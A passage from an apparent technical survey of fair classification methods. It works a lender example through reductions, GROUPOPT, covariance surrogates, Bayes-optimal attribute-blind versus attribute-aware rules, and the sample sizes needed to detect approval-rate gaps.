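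The players reach an approximate equilibrium by playing repeatedly. In each round the rule player makes one call to the cost-sensitive learner and gets the cheapest rule for the current multipliers. The multiplier player follows the exponentiated-gradient method, which keeps a running total $\theta_k$ for each constraint *k* and sets

$$\lambda_k=B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_{j}e^{\theta_j}}.$$

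After each round, $\theta_k$ increases by a step size η times the amount by which the latest rule exceeds limit *k*, or decreases by η times the amount by which the rule falls below it. This raises the penalty on violated constraints and lowers it on slack ones.

In the lender's example, with a single constraint, *B* = 1 and η = 1, the total θ starts at zero, so λ is 0.5 and the learner returns "approve everyone". This rule is 10 points under the cap, so θ falls by 0.1 and λ falls to 0.475. The learner returns the same rule for the next four rounds, and θ falls by 0.1 each time. In round six, θ is −0.5 and λ is 0.378, and the learner returns "approve good histories only". That rule is 20 points over the cap, so θ rises to −0.3, its value in round four. The learner therefore keeps repeating rounds four to six, returning "approve everyone" twice and then "approve good histories only" once.

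The final rule averages all the rounds by drawing one of the collected classifiers at random for each applicant. After 300 rounds, 99 of the classifiers approve only applicants with good histories and 201 approve everyone. The gap is 9.9 points and the error is 35.5%. The weights on these two kinds of classifier approach one third and two thirds, the weights in the best permitted rule.

The procedure stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen amount ν. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for demographic parity this takes at most 16*B*² log(2*m* + 1)/ν² rounds, where *m* is the number of groups. This bound grows slowly with the number of groups but with the square of *B*. Setting *B* too low can leave a large gap. If the lender had set it at 0.3, the multiplier could never have reached 0.4 and every round would have returned the rule with the 30-point gap. In general, the rule may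 exceed the limits on the training data by up to (1 + 2ν)/*B*, so a *B* of 100 keeps the excess to about one point.

These proofs assume that each call to the learner returns the rule with the lowest weighted error in its family. Common learners such as logistic regression do not guarantee this, because they minimize a smooth substitute for the error count. The lender should therefore measure the gap of the final rule instead of relying on the theorem.

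### The grid-search variant

An organisation that wants a single deterministic classifier can skip the game, try a range of multipliers, and keep the rule whose balance of error and gap it prefers. With two groups, the search for demographic parity covers only one dimension, because the two groups' adjustments, weighted by group size, must sum to zero. With four groups, it covers three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider computationally prohibitive.

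For the lender, grid search can return only the three rules in the multiplier table, so the best it can do under the 10-point cap is "approve everyone". With finer features, neighbouring multipliers usually give slightly different rules, and one of them may come close to the cap.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

Agarwal and colleagues tested the approach on four public datasets: US census records for predicting high income (48,842 people), criminal records from the COMPAS dataset for predicting reoffending (7,918), law students' records for predicting who passes the bar exam (20,649), and Dutch census records for predicting a prestigious occupation (60,420). They trained on three quarters of each dataset and tested on the rest, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees as the underlying learners. They varied the allowed fairness violation from 0.001 to 0.1.

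"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" compares its game-based method with relabelling, with reweighting the data, and with Hardt, Price and Srebro's adjustment of an already trained score. On test data, the game-based method matched or beat the others, within statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often gave rules that another method improved on in both error and disparity. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity. Adjusting the trained score made disparity indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more errors than the game-based method made at a similar disparity. Almost every method cut disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the relative rise in error was largest on the Dutch data. Grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities in training but performed almost identically to the game-based method on the test data.

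The rules in these experiments could use sex or race directly, so the results do not show how well attribute-blind rules perform. Agarwal and colleagues included the attribute as a feature for every method to make the comparison even, because adjusting a trained score requires the attribute at prediction. Their algorithm does not need the attribute as a feature, but a lender that removed it might have to accept more errors for the same gap.

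### GROUPOPT: searching over target error rates

The reductions approach needs linear constraints for the players' averages to converge to the best mixture. Some objectives lack this structure. Alabi and colleagues give the example of a lender that must not approve anyone who would default. The lender minimizes its error rate plus the square of the difference between women's and men's shares of the approved applicants. This objective can have a local minimum, where every small change to the rule makes the objective worse even though a quite different rule would be better. A method that improves its rule step by step can get stuck there.

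Their algorithm, GROUPOPT, avoids this by searching over vectors of losses instead of rules. Each vector describes a rule by its loss for each combination of group and label. For the lender, the four entries are the false positive and false negative rates in group a and the same two rates in group b. The lender's best rule under the 10-point cap has losses of 0.80, 0.05, 0.73 and 0.14, to two decimals.

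GROUPOPT lays a grid over all possible loss vectors and sorts the grid points by the objective, from best to worst. It then tests each point in that order until it finds one that some mixture of permitted rules can approximately achieve. The earliest points, such as no errors in any group, are usually unachievable. Because the points are sorted, the first one that passes the test is close to the best achievable result, even if the objective has local minima.

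To test a target, the algorithm repeatedly calls a linear optimizer, a procedure that finds the rule with the lowest weighted sum of losses. Each weight is the average loss so far minus the target loss. If the lender starts from "approve everyone", whose losses are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.27 above the target, and the false negative rates are 0.05 and 0.14 below it. The next call therefore puts positive weights on false positives and negative weights on false negatives, and returns "refuse everyone". Later calls correct this overshoot, and the average losses of the collected rules move towards the target. If they end close enough, the algorithm returns a uniform random choice among those rules; otherwise it moves on to the next target.

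When a group has a negative weight, the learner must favor errors in that group, which an ordinary agnostic learner cannot do directly. Alabi and colleagues solve this by flipping labels at random. They scale each example's weight to a number *s* between −1 and 1, and keep its label with probability (1 + *s*)/2. A weight of 1 always keeps the label, a weight of 0 replaces it with a coin toss, and a weight of −1 always reverses it. The error on the altered data then equals the weighted error on the original data plus a constant, so a rule that minimizes one minimizes the other. The features don't change, which is useful because some agnostic learners work only for particular distributions of features.

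The paper's Theorem 3 states that if the objective changes by no more than the distance between two loss vectors, GROUPOPT comes within ε of the best value in the comparison class, and for a fixed number of loss entries, the number of calls grows only polynomially in 1/ε. A steeper objective needs a proportionally finer grid. Corollary 5 applies this to classification. With an efficient agnostic learner for a family of rules, one can efficiently optimize any function of the groups' false positive and false negative rates that meets the same condition, with a chosen probability of success.

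The polynomial bound is very large here. The grid can have up to (5/ε)ᴷ*K*^(*K*/2) points, where *K* is the number of loss entries. With the lender's four entries and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 100 values in each direction, or 10⁸ targets. Testing one target can take about 92,000 calls. With the eight combinations of race, gender and label in Alabi and colleagues' own example, the grid would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ points at the same accuracy.

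Constraints increase the number of grid points needed. If the lender enforced its cap through a penalty, the penalty would have to be about 22 times the excess for the general bound to limit the excess to 5 points at this accuracy. This would make the objective about 22 times as steep, so the four-dimensional grid would need more than 200,000 times as many points.

GROUPOPT is therefore best read as a proof that complex group objectives are not fundamentally harder than average error when there are few groups. The lender does not need it, because minimizing an error rate with a cap on the approval gap is a convex problem. For convex objectives, Alabi and colleagues point to an older algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of groups as well.

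The paper appears to swap the names of two formulas, which matters to anyone implementing its other objectives. It labels 1 − FNR*ₖ* "precision", but this is the share of repayers whom the rule approves, normally called recall. The formula it labels "recall" gives the share of approved people who repay, which is precision. The swap doesn't affect the F1 score, because F1 combines the two symmetrically.

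### Covariance as a stand-in for the approval gap

Both methods call a learner many times. A cheaper alternative trains once, with a smooth function in place of the approval gap. The gap is awkward to optimize because a person's decision jumps from refusal to approval as their score crosses zero, and a small change in the rule usually changes no decision at all. The constraint of Zafar and colleagues replaces the decision with the score itself. For a score *s*(*x*) it limits the size of

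$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (A_i-\bar A)\,s(x_i),$$

the covariance between the attribute and the score, where $\bar A$ is the average value of the attribute. For a linear score this expression is linear in the weights, so standard convex optimization can handle it. A function that stands in for another in this way is a surrogate.

Zero covariance means that the two groups have the same average score, but a group's approval rate is the share of its members who score above zero. Suppose eight of ten men score 1 and the other two score −4, while eight of ten women score −1 and the other two score 4. In each group, the two people far from the boundary offset the eight near it, so both averages and the covariance are zero. The rule still approves 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

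*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) identifies such large-margin points as a general problem for surrogates that can grow without limit. It lists counterexamples from several papers, including a later one by Zafar's group. In one, adding a single extreme point to a synthetic dataset greatly shifted the decision boundary. In another, optimizing with a fairness constraint or penalty produced unfair rules on the US census and COMPAS data. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) also warns that a model may satisfy several existing relaxations and still be unfair.

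A surrogate that approximates the jump more closely gives better control over disparity. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), models trained with a smoothed step came close to the intended limit on disparity, while those trained with a sigmoid, a more gradual S-shaped curve, missed it by a wide margin. The paper also imposed limits on covariance, but it was hard to work out which covariance limit corresponds to a given limit on disparity. However, the closer approximation makes the problem nonconvex, so an optimizer may stop at a local solution.

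### When a surrogate gives the right decisions

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, from November 2026, reaches a more favourable conclusion about a method very close to Zafar's that uses a penalty instead of a cap. It examines when the rule that minimizes the smooth objective makes the same decisions as the rule that minimizes the true error plus the true fairness penalty.

For demographic parity, the answer depends on three conditions on the slopes of the surrogate functions at a score of zero, where refusal turns into approval. Two adapt classical requirements: raising a score must be better for repayers than for defaulters, and the upward and downward pressures on a borderline person's score must cancel. The third is new. The slopes for repayers and defaulters in the accuracy term must differ by the same amount as the slopes for the two groups in the fairness term. This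 puts both terms on the same scale, since making the fairness term twice as steep would have the same effect as doubling the penalty. Logistic loss combined with a covariance penalty meets all three conditions.

In the lender's population, the smooth objective approves people with poor histories once the paper's multiplier exceeds 0.8 and refuses people with good histories once it exceeds 2.2. The paper's multipliers are twice as large as those used so far, so these are the same switching points as 0.4 and 1.1. Once the paper's multiplier exceeds 3.8, the objective has no minimum, because the learner can keep lowering it by raising the score of people with poor histories. The paper proves that this pair of functions has such an upper limit on the multiplier in general, and that the limit depends on the data.

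The theorem is consistent with the counterexamples because a covariance penalty can lead to the right decisions for a given weight on unfairness even though covariance is a poor measure of the gap. A lender using this method should vary the penalty and measure approval rates, rather than set a covariance limit and assume that the gap is within its cap. The theorem also allows the score to be any function of the features, so a linear score may not produce the right decisions.

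*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* tests the method on 150,000 consumer credit records, with age under 25 as the protected attribute and age left out of the features. The baseline was a support vector machine that counted a missed delinquency as four times as bad as a false alarm. Its true positive rates for the two age groups differed by 12.7 percentage points. A penalty of 0.9 reduced the difference to 0.15 points and hardly changed the weighted error (0.0399 against 0.0401), but a penalty of 2 raised the difference to 48.9 points. A logistic model showed the same pattern, with its smallest difference, about half a point, at a penalty near 0.4.

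The near-zero difference may be unreliable because only about 217 people in the data were both under 25 and seriously delinquent, and the researchers picked the best penalty from the same results they report. The positive label is delinquency, so the method equalized the share of future delinquents the model identifies in each age group. It did not limit how often the model wrongly flags young borrowers who would repay.

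### Deterministic alternatives to a lottery

The reductions approach and GROUPOPT both return a random choice among many classifiers, which is awkward to store and explain. Alabi and colleagues note that a mixture of at most *K* + 1 classifiers can always reproduce the same losses, so the lender, with four entries, needs at most five.

*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) simplifies the lottery differently. It shows that, for performance measures based on counts of correct and wrong decisions, a classifier needs to randomize only for people exactly at its cut-off. The lender's best rule already does this, since it randomizes only among people with poor histories.

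*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* extends the reductions approach to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as approving a loan, refusing it or referring it to a loan officer. It also adds an entropy term with weight τ to the objective, which gives a small reward for randomness. The best rule then chooses each outcome with a probability that changes smoothly with the multipliers, instead of jumping from one decision to another. With τ = 0.05, a single multiplier of about 0.45 would give the lender its 10-point gap, by approving nearly everyone with a good history and about two thirds of those with a poor one. The lender no longer needs to average hundreds of classifiers, but each decision is still partly random. As τ shrinks, the rule becomes nearly deterministic and the jump at 0.4 returns.

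*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* points out that a randomized rule offers significant protection against manipulation by applicants if it gives similar people similar chances. A small change to an application can then improve the applicant's chances only slightly, whereas under a fixed cut-off it can turn a refusal into an approval.

### Current software

Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, which has since grown into a general fairness toolkit. AIF360, another widely used toolkit, includes the exponentiated-gradient and grid-search versions of their algorithm.

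Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, examined the online documentation of 20 methods in these two toolkits and in three newer packages, error-parity, fairret and OxonFair. They found that the documentation doesn't give basic facts about a method in a consistent place, and sometimes omits them. They found no clear statement of which kinds of protected attribute the reductions methods in either toolkit can handle, such as several attributes at once. This matters most for grid search, which becomes impractical beyond two or three groups. They also found no statement of whether AIF360's grid search guarantees fairness.

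The eight characteristics that Defrance and colleagues tabulate do not include whether the finished rule needs the protected attribute at prediction. With the reductions approach, that depends on which features the user supplies. The software receives the attribute separately for the fairness constraint, but it will still learn an attribute-aware rule if the user also leaves that column among the features, as the 2018 experiments did. A lender can check for this by changing the recorded group of past applicants and confirming that nobody's probability of approval changes.

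## The most accurate fair rule without the attribute, and what exclusion costs

The reductions approach and GROUPOPT search for a good rule using a sample of past borrowers. A lender that knew the full distribution of features, labels and groups could instead use a short formula for the most accurate attribute-blind rule under a cap on the approval gap. The formula shows how a rule can narrow a gap between groups without receiving anyone's group. Comparing this rule with the best attribute-aware rule shows how much accuracy the lender loses by excluding the attribute.

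### Deriving the best blind rule

Call the groups 1 and 2, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their shares of the population. A blind rule is a function *f*(*x*), the probability of approving a person with features *x*. Let η(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) be the probability that such a person repays. The error rate is then

$$\operatorname{err}(f)=E\big[f(X)(1-\eta(X))+(1-f(X))\,\eta(X)\big]=E[\eta(X)]-E\big[f(X)\,(2\eta(X)-1)\big].$$

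The term E[η(*X*)] is the same for every rule, so only the second term affects which rule is best. In that term, approving a person counts for 2η(*x*) − 1, which is positive when the person is more likely to repay than to default. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule therefore approves everyone whose η(*x*) exceeds 1/2.

The approval gap can take the same form. The approval rate in group 1 is the average of *f* over the group's members. Since *f* depends only on the features, we can also average over the whole population and weight each *x* by the chance that a person with those features belongs to group 1:

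$$P(\text{approve}\mid A=1)=\frac{E\big[f(X)\,P(A=1\mid X)\big]}{p_1}.$$

Subtracting the same expression for group 2 gives

$$\operatorname{gap}(f)=E\big[f(X)\,\varphi(X)\big],\qquad \varphi(x)=\frac{P(A=1\mid x)}{p_1}-\frac{P(A=2\mid x)}{p_2}.$$

The weight φ(*x*) is positive if the features *x* are more common in group 1 than in group 2, negative if they are more common in group 2, and zero if they are equally common in both.

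Now suppose the most accurate rule favours group 1 by more than the cap γ. With a multiplier λ as the price of each unit of gap, the Lagrangian is

$$L(f,\lambda)=E[\eta(X)]-E\big[f(X)\,\{2\eta(X)-1-\lambda\varphi(X)\}\big]-\lambda\gamma.$$

For a fixed λ, the lender can minimize this separately for each *x*, by approving whenever the expression in braces is positive. The best blind rule therefore approves when

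$$2\eta(x)-1>\lambda\varphi(x),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \eta(x)>\frac12+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\varphi(x).$$

Until the gap closes, raising λ never widens the gap or reduces the error, so the lender raises λ from zero until the gap meets the cap. If some applicants are exactly on the boundary at that value of λ, the lender may have to approve a fraction of them at random.

For the lender with 200 applicants, with group a as group 1, the formula gives the same switching points as before. For good credit histories, 2η − 1 is 0.6 and φ is about 0.55, so the decision switches at λ = 1.1. For poor histories, the values are about −0.27 and −0.67, so it switches at λ = 0.4. At λ = 0.4, everyone with a poor history is exactly on the boundary, which is why the best rule under the 10-point cap needs a lottery.

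Several groups of researchers arrived at this rule. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, derived it for exact demographic parity with any number of groups. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived it for any cap from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result that identifies the statistical test that detects the most true effects for a given rate of false alarms. They credit Menon and Williamson (2018) with an earlier characterization without an explicit form. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) presents the best fair rule, with or without the attribute, as a shifted version of the best unconstrained rule.

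### A threshold that moves with a guess about the group

The rule takes only the permitted features *x* as input, but its threshold depends on P(*A* = 1 | *x*), the probability that someone with those features belongs to group 1. Training uses the group column to estimate this probability as a function of *x*, and the finished rule uses that function to set the threshold.

Suppose the groups are equal in size and λ is 0.1.

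| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of repaying, η | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Probability of being in group 2 | 80% | 10% |
| φ | 0.2/0.5 − 0.8/0.5 = −1.2 | 0.9/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.6 |
| Threshold, 1/2 + 0.05φ | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

Without the constraint, both decisions would be reversed. The rule approves the applicant who is less likely to repay, because people with those features mostly belong to group 2. It would also approve the 20% of such people who belong to group 1. Two members of the same group can therefore face different thresholds, and the rule can rank the one who is less likely to repay above the other.

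Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, derive the same rule by choosing which unconstrained decisions to reverse. Reversing a decision lowers accuracy only slightly if the lender was nearly indifferent, and it narrows the gap a lot if the applicant's features are much more common in one group. Their "bias score" is the reduction in the gap divided by the loss of accuracy, and the best rule reverses every decision whose score is above a cut-off. The two applicants above have scores of 1.2/0.1 = 12 and 1.6/0.1 = 16. Both are above the cut-off of 1/λ = 10, so the rule reverses both decisions.

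Gaucher and colleagues point out that demographic parity is not guaranteed if a lender replaces the probability of group membership with a guess, assigning each applicant to the likelier group and applying that group's threshold from the best attribute-aware rule. This treats an applicant with a 51% chance of being in group 2 the same as one with a 99% chance, although approving the second does far more to narrow the gap in approval rates.

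The threshold adjustments average out to zero across the population, as Gaucher and colleagues also note, so the average threshold is still 1/2.

### Other criteria, more groups and more outcomes

Under equal opportunity, the rule keeps its form, and Zeng and colleagues derive the weight that replaces φ:

$$\varphi_{\mathrm{EO}}(x)=\frac{P(A=1,Y=1\mid x)}{P(A=1,Y=1)}-\frac{P(A=2,Y=1\mid x)}{P(A=2,Y=1)}.$$

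The lender now has to know, for each group, how likely a person with features *x* is to both belong to that group and repay. For demographic parity, two separate models are enough, one for repayment and one for group membership. For equal opportunity, Chen and colleagues use a model that predicts the four combinations of group and label.

In the lender's population, approving only people with good histories gives true positive rates of 86% in group a and 57% in group b. To reduce this 29-point gap to 10 points, the best blind rule also approves about 66% of people with poor histories. Its error rate is 35.4%, almost the same as under demographic parity.

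Equalized odds needs two weights, one for repayers and one for defaulters, with a multiplier for each. In a synthetic example from Chen and colleagues, the best rule reversed some decisions when the allowed disparity was 15 points, but restored them when the limit was tightened to one point. This happens because the two multipliers can change in different proportions as the limit tightens, so no single score measures how strongly a decision contributes to unfairness.

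*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the rule to several protected attributes by treating each combination, such as race with sex, as its own group. The threshold then depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group. The result also covers limits on the ratio of a group's approval rate to the overall rate.

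For decisions with more than two outcomes, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* gives each outcome *i* a score, which under demographic parity is

$$\beta_i(x)=\eta_i(x)+\sum_a \lambda_{i,a}\left(1-\frac{P(A=a\mid x)}{p_a}\right),$$

where $\eta_i(x)$ is the probability that *i* is the correct label. The best blind rule picks the outcome with the highest score and may randomize between tied outcomes. The term in brackets is positive for people who are less likely than average to be in group *a*. For the applicant with an 80% chance of being in group 2, it is 0.6 for group 1 and −0.6 for group 2. A multiplier of 0.05 on group 1 would raise that outcome's score by 0.03. With two outcomes and two groups, the formula reduces to the threshold rule above. The theorem also holds when many people have identical features, a case that the basic versions of the two-outcome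 results exclude by assumption.

### The best rule with the attribute

A lender that may use the attribute knows each applicant's group, so the probabilities in φ become 0 or 1. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* notes that this makes the aware problem a special case of the blind one. Under demographic parity, the best aware rule compares the repayment probability given both features and group with a threshold of 1/2 + λ/(2*p*₁) for group 1 and 1/2 − λ/(2*p*₂) for group 2.

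With equal groups and λ = 0.1, these thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. Each blind threshold in the table is the average of the two, weighted by the applicant's chance of belonging to each group: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44 for the first applicant, and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for the second. This holds when both rules use the same λ, but they usually need different values of λ to meet the same cap.

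The best aware rule is always at least as accurate as the best blind one. A blind rule is an aware rule that ignores the protected attribute, so a lender choosing among aware rules can still pick any blind rule. This holds for any fairness constraint and any measure of accuracy, provided that the lender knows the distribution.

In the lender's population, the difference is large. Both rules do best to start by approving only people with good histories, which leaves a 30-point gap and 55 errors. Approving people in group b with poor histories, 40% of whom repay, narrows the gap with the fewest added errors. Each such approval adds 0.2 errors on average and narrows the gap by one point. The aware rule approves only 20 of these 60 people.

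| Under a 10-point cap | Best blind rule | Best aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good histories approved | All 110 | All 110 |
| Poor histories approved in group a | 20 of 30 | None |
| Poor histories approved in group b | 40 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Approval rates in a and b | 90% and 80% | 70% and 60% |
| Errors among 200 people | 71 (35.5%) | 59 (29.5%) |

For every two people with poor histories that the blind rule approves in group b, it must also approve one in group a. The two approvals in b add 0.4 errors in total. The one in a adds another 0.4, because only 30% of people with poor histories in group a repay, and it also cancels half of the progress on the gap. The blind rule therefore makes 0.8 extra errors for each point by which it narrows the gap, four times as many as the aware rule.

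The cap raises the aware rule's error rate by two points, from 27.5% to 29.5%, and excluding the attribute adds another six. Under exact parity, the aware rule would have an error rate of 30.5% and the blind rule 39.5%. Under equal opportunity with a 10-point cap, the error rates are 30.2% and 35.4%.

In these figures, lending to someone who would default and refusing someone who would repay count as equally bad. The blind rule approves 20 more people in each group than the aware rule, so someone who cares mainly about access to credit might prefer it despite its extra errors.

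With finer features, the first reductions in the gap usually add the least error. Zeng and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further point of gap removed adds at least as much error as the one before. The proof requires only that the gap be linear in the decisions, which holds whether or not the rule uses the attribute. The multiplier λ is the error added by removing the next point. In the lender's population, it stays constant at 0.4 for the blind rule and 0.1 for the aware rule, because each rule only ever has one kind of applicant left to move.

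### When exclusion costs nothing

If the features determine each person's group exactly, the blind and aware rules are the same. The probabilities in φ are again 0 or 1, so the blind rule applies the threshold for each person's group. Lipton and colleagues write this case as *A* = *g*(*x*) for some function *g*. Replacing *A* with *g*(*x*) turns any aware rule into a formally blind one with identical decisions, which they consider no less legally suspect than the original.

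Features that only partly determine the group can remove most of the error added by excluding the attribute. Suppose the lender also records which of two districts each applicant lives in. In every credit category, 80% of group b and 20% of group a live in the east district, and within each group the district has no relation to repayment. Among applicants in the east with poor histories, 48 belong to group b and 6 to group a. The best blind rule approves about 48% of these 54 people and refuses everyone else with a poor history. Its error rate is 30.4%, compared with 35.5% for the best blind rule without the district and 29.5% for the aware rule.

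The district is useful here only as a proxy for the protected attribute. Lipton and colleagues warn that methods like this encourage practitioners to add features that predict the protected attribute but not necessarily the outcome, because these features improve the measured results. A compliance officer who removed the district because it is an obvious proxy would raise the error rate by five points at the same approval gap.

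Excluding the attribute can also reduce accuracy when there is no fairness constraint, if the attribute helps to predict repayment. This lender loses no accuracy in that case. In both groups, people with poor histories repay less than half the time and people with good histories repay 80% of the time, so knowing an applicant's group would not change the most accurate decision.

### Can parity force a rule to treat everyone alike?

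At the opposite extreme, the features carry no information about the group. They then have the same distribution in both groups, so φ(*x*) is zero for every *x* and every blind rule approves the two groups at equal rates, as Gaucher and colleagues also observe. Lipton and colleagues write that parity would be possible in this case only through a trivial solution, such as approving everybody or nobody, but this is wrong for demographic parity.

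The same holds when the groups repay at different rates. Suppose another lender has 100 applicants in each group, and half of each group have good credit histories. In group a, 45 of the 50 people with good histories repay, as do 15 of the 50 with poor histories. In group b, 20 of the 50 people with each kind of history repay. Overall, 60% of group a and 40% of group b repay, but credit history reveals nothing about group membership. Approving only people with good histories achieves exact parity by accepting 50% of each group, and it makes 70 errors. Approving everyone or refusing everyone would make 100 errors.

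The claim holds for this lender under exact equal opportunity. If the lender approves only applicants with good histories, it approves 45 of the 60 repayers in group a (75%) and 20 of the 40 in group b (50%). If it approves applicants with good histories with probability *p* and those with poor histories with probability *q*, the gap in true positive rates is 25(*p* − *q*) points. The gap is zero only when *p* = *q*, which gives every applicant the same chance of approval. The features predict repayment well in group a and not at all in group b, although they do not reveal the group.

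Demographic parity can also leave nothing better than a constant rule, but the cause is different. It happened to the first lender, whose only exactly fair rules gave everyone the same chance of approval, even though credit history does carry information about the group. In general, it happens when φ(*x*) rises or falls in a straight line with η(*x*). Since φ averages zero, it must then equal *k*(η(*x*) − η̄) for some non-zero *k*, where η̄ is the overall repayment rate. Exact parity sets E[*f*(*X*)φ(*X*)] to zero, and it follows that

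$$E[f(X)\,\eta(X)]=\bar\eta\,E[f(X)].$$

The people a fair rule approves therefore repay at the same rate as the whole population, so no fair blind rule is more accurate than the better of approving everyone and refusing everyone. With a single feature that has two values, like credit history, the straight-line relation holds as long as the feature carries some information about both group and repayment, but it can fail when a second feature, such as district, is added.

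A constant rule is therefore the most accurate option under demographic parity when the features carry the same signal about group and repayment. If the features carry no signal about the group, parity does not reduce the accuracy of a rule that doesn't use the attribute.

### Theorem 4 and the 2018 experiments

Lipton and colleagues gave the best-known argument that excluding the attribute reduces accuracy. Their Theorem 4 compares the best aware rule with a blind rule that approves the same share of each group. The aware rule approves the people in each group who are most likely to repay. If the blind rule makes different decisions, it must replace some of these people with others from the same group who are less likely to repay, so it is less accurate.

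The theorem holds the approval rates fixed, so it accounts for only part of the accuracy lost by excluding the attribute. For the lender with 200 applicants, it would compare the blind rule's 71 errors with those of an aware rule that also approves 90% of group a and 80% of group b. That aware rule would approve everyone with a good history and fill the remaining places with people with poor histories, so it would also make 71 errors. The whole six-point difference arises because the aware rule can meet the cap with other approval rates, which the inclusion argument covers but the theorem does not.

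The paper also compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The blind method was the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. The aware method started from an unconstrained classifier and changed the decisions whose reversal narrowed the disparity most per unit of accuracy lost, until its accuracy fell to the blind method's. Half of each dataset was held out for testing. The ratios below are the disadvantaged group's rate of positive decisions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% means parity.

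| Dataset (records) | Protected attribute | Unconstrained: accuracy, ratio | Blind method: accuracy, ratio | Aware thresholds: ratio at the blind method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (32,561) | Sex | 85%, 31% | 85%, 29% | 53% |
| Marketing (45,211) | Marital status | 89%, 82% | 89%, 102% | 100% |
| Credit default (30,000) | Sex | 82%, 88% | 74%, 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition (1,470) | Marital status | 87%, 65% | 86%, 69% | 100% |
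| Customer attrition (7,043) | Marital status | 80%, 49% | 79%, 84% | 100% |

Aware thresholds came much closer to parity on four of the five datasets. On the marketing data, both methods practically reached it.

These differences reflect both the exclusion of the attribute and the shortcomings of one training method. On the credit data, the covariance constraint lowered accuracy by eight points and moved the ratio further from parity. The unconstrained classifier, which also did not use the protected attribute, did better on both measures, so exclusion cannot explain the loss. On the income data, the constraint again made the ratio slightly worse. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the method is an approximation that guarantees neither accuracy nor full parity, and say that they did not set out to judge any particular method. Their experiments cannot show how a better blind method would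 have performed.

Their admissions data support the same conclusion. The researchers took records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme and changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections, to imitate past bias. The unconstrained classifier had a ratio of 71.4%. At equal accuracy, the covariance method reached 77.6% and aware thresholds 78.3%. The covariance method could not go any higher, but aware thresholds got close to 100% while losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance, so a blind method had little information about gender to use.

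### More recent comparisons

Methods built on the optimal formula give a fairer test. Chen and colleagues estimated their bias scores from data and applied them to US census records, the COMPAS criminal records and the CelebA celebrity photographs. They report results competitive with methods that adjust a trained classifier using the attribute at prediction. This is consistent with the inclusion argument, which compares the best rule of each kind, because a practical aware method may fall short of the best aware rule.

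A lender can also compare any method with the theoretical limit. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest error an aware rule could achieve at each level of disparity. The estimate requires only each person's group and a "soft label", the probability that the person's label is positive. The procedure calculates the two groups' thresholds for a given multiplier, estimates the resulting error and disparity, and adjusts the multiplier until the disparity reaches the chosen level.

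Since blind rules are a subset of aware rules, no blind rule can beat this curve either. The distance between the curve and a trained blind rule is the accuracy lost by excluding the attribute plus any lost in training. To separate the two losses, the lender would need the corresponding curve for blind rules. Under demographic parity, computing that curve requires only two numbers per applicant, η(*x*) and P(*A* = 1 | *x*), because the best blind rule's error and gap depend on the features only through them.

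*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) uses a similar analysis of the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's utility and group fairness, and concludes more broadly that optimizing them tends to produce group-dependent thresholds. This happens whether someone sets the thresholds openly or a training algorithm arrives at them inside an opaque model. In a blind rule, the dependence appears as the shifting threshold, which is harder to inspect than two published cut-offs.

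With a finite sample, excluding the attribute has a further disadvantage. A blind rule depends on an estimate of P(*A* = 1 | *x*), whereas an aware rule uses each person's recorded group. Errors in that estimate can make the blind rule's decisions less accurate or leave a wider gap than the lender intended.

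## How much data and computation the learner needs

A lender has only a sample of past borrowers, not the probabilities in the formula for the best blind rule. It must use this sample both to choose a rule and to check the gap between groups. If the sample is too small, a rule may look fair on it but be unfair to new applicants. Even with plenty of data, finding the best fair rule in a family can take too long.

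### Why a gap can hide in a sample

Suppose that, in the whole population, a rule approves 50% of the men who would repay and 40% of the women who would repay. If the archive contains 25 women who repaid, the rule approves at least 13 of them (52%) in about 15% of such samples. In those cases, the lender has no sign that the rule disadvantages women who would repay.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, explain that equal rates in a sample almost never mean exactly equal rates in the population. Exact equality is often impossible even within the sample. If the sample has two repayers from one group and three from the other, a deterministic rule can approve 0, 1/2 or all of the first group's repayers and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or all of the second's, so the rates match only if it approves all five or none. Woodworth and colleagues therefore allow the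 two groups' true positive rates to differ by up to a tolerance α, and their false positive rates to differ by up to the same amount.

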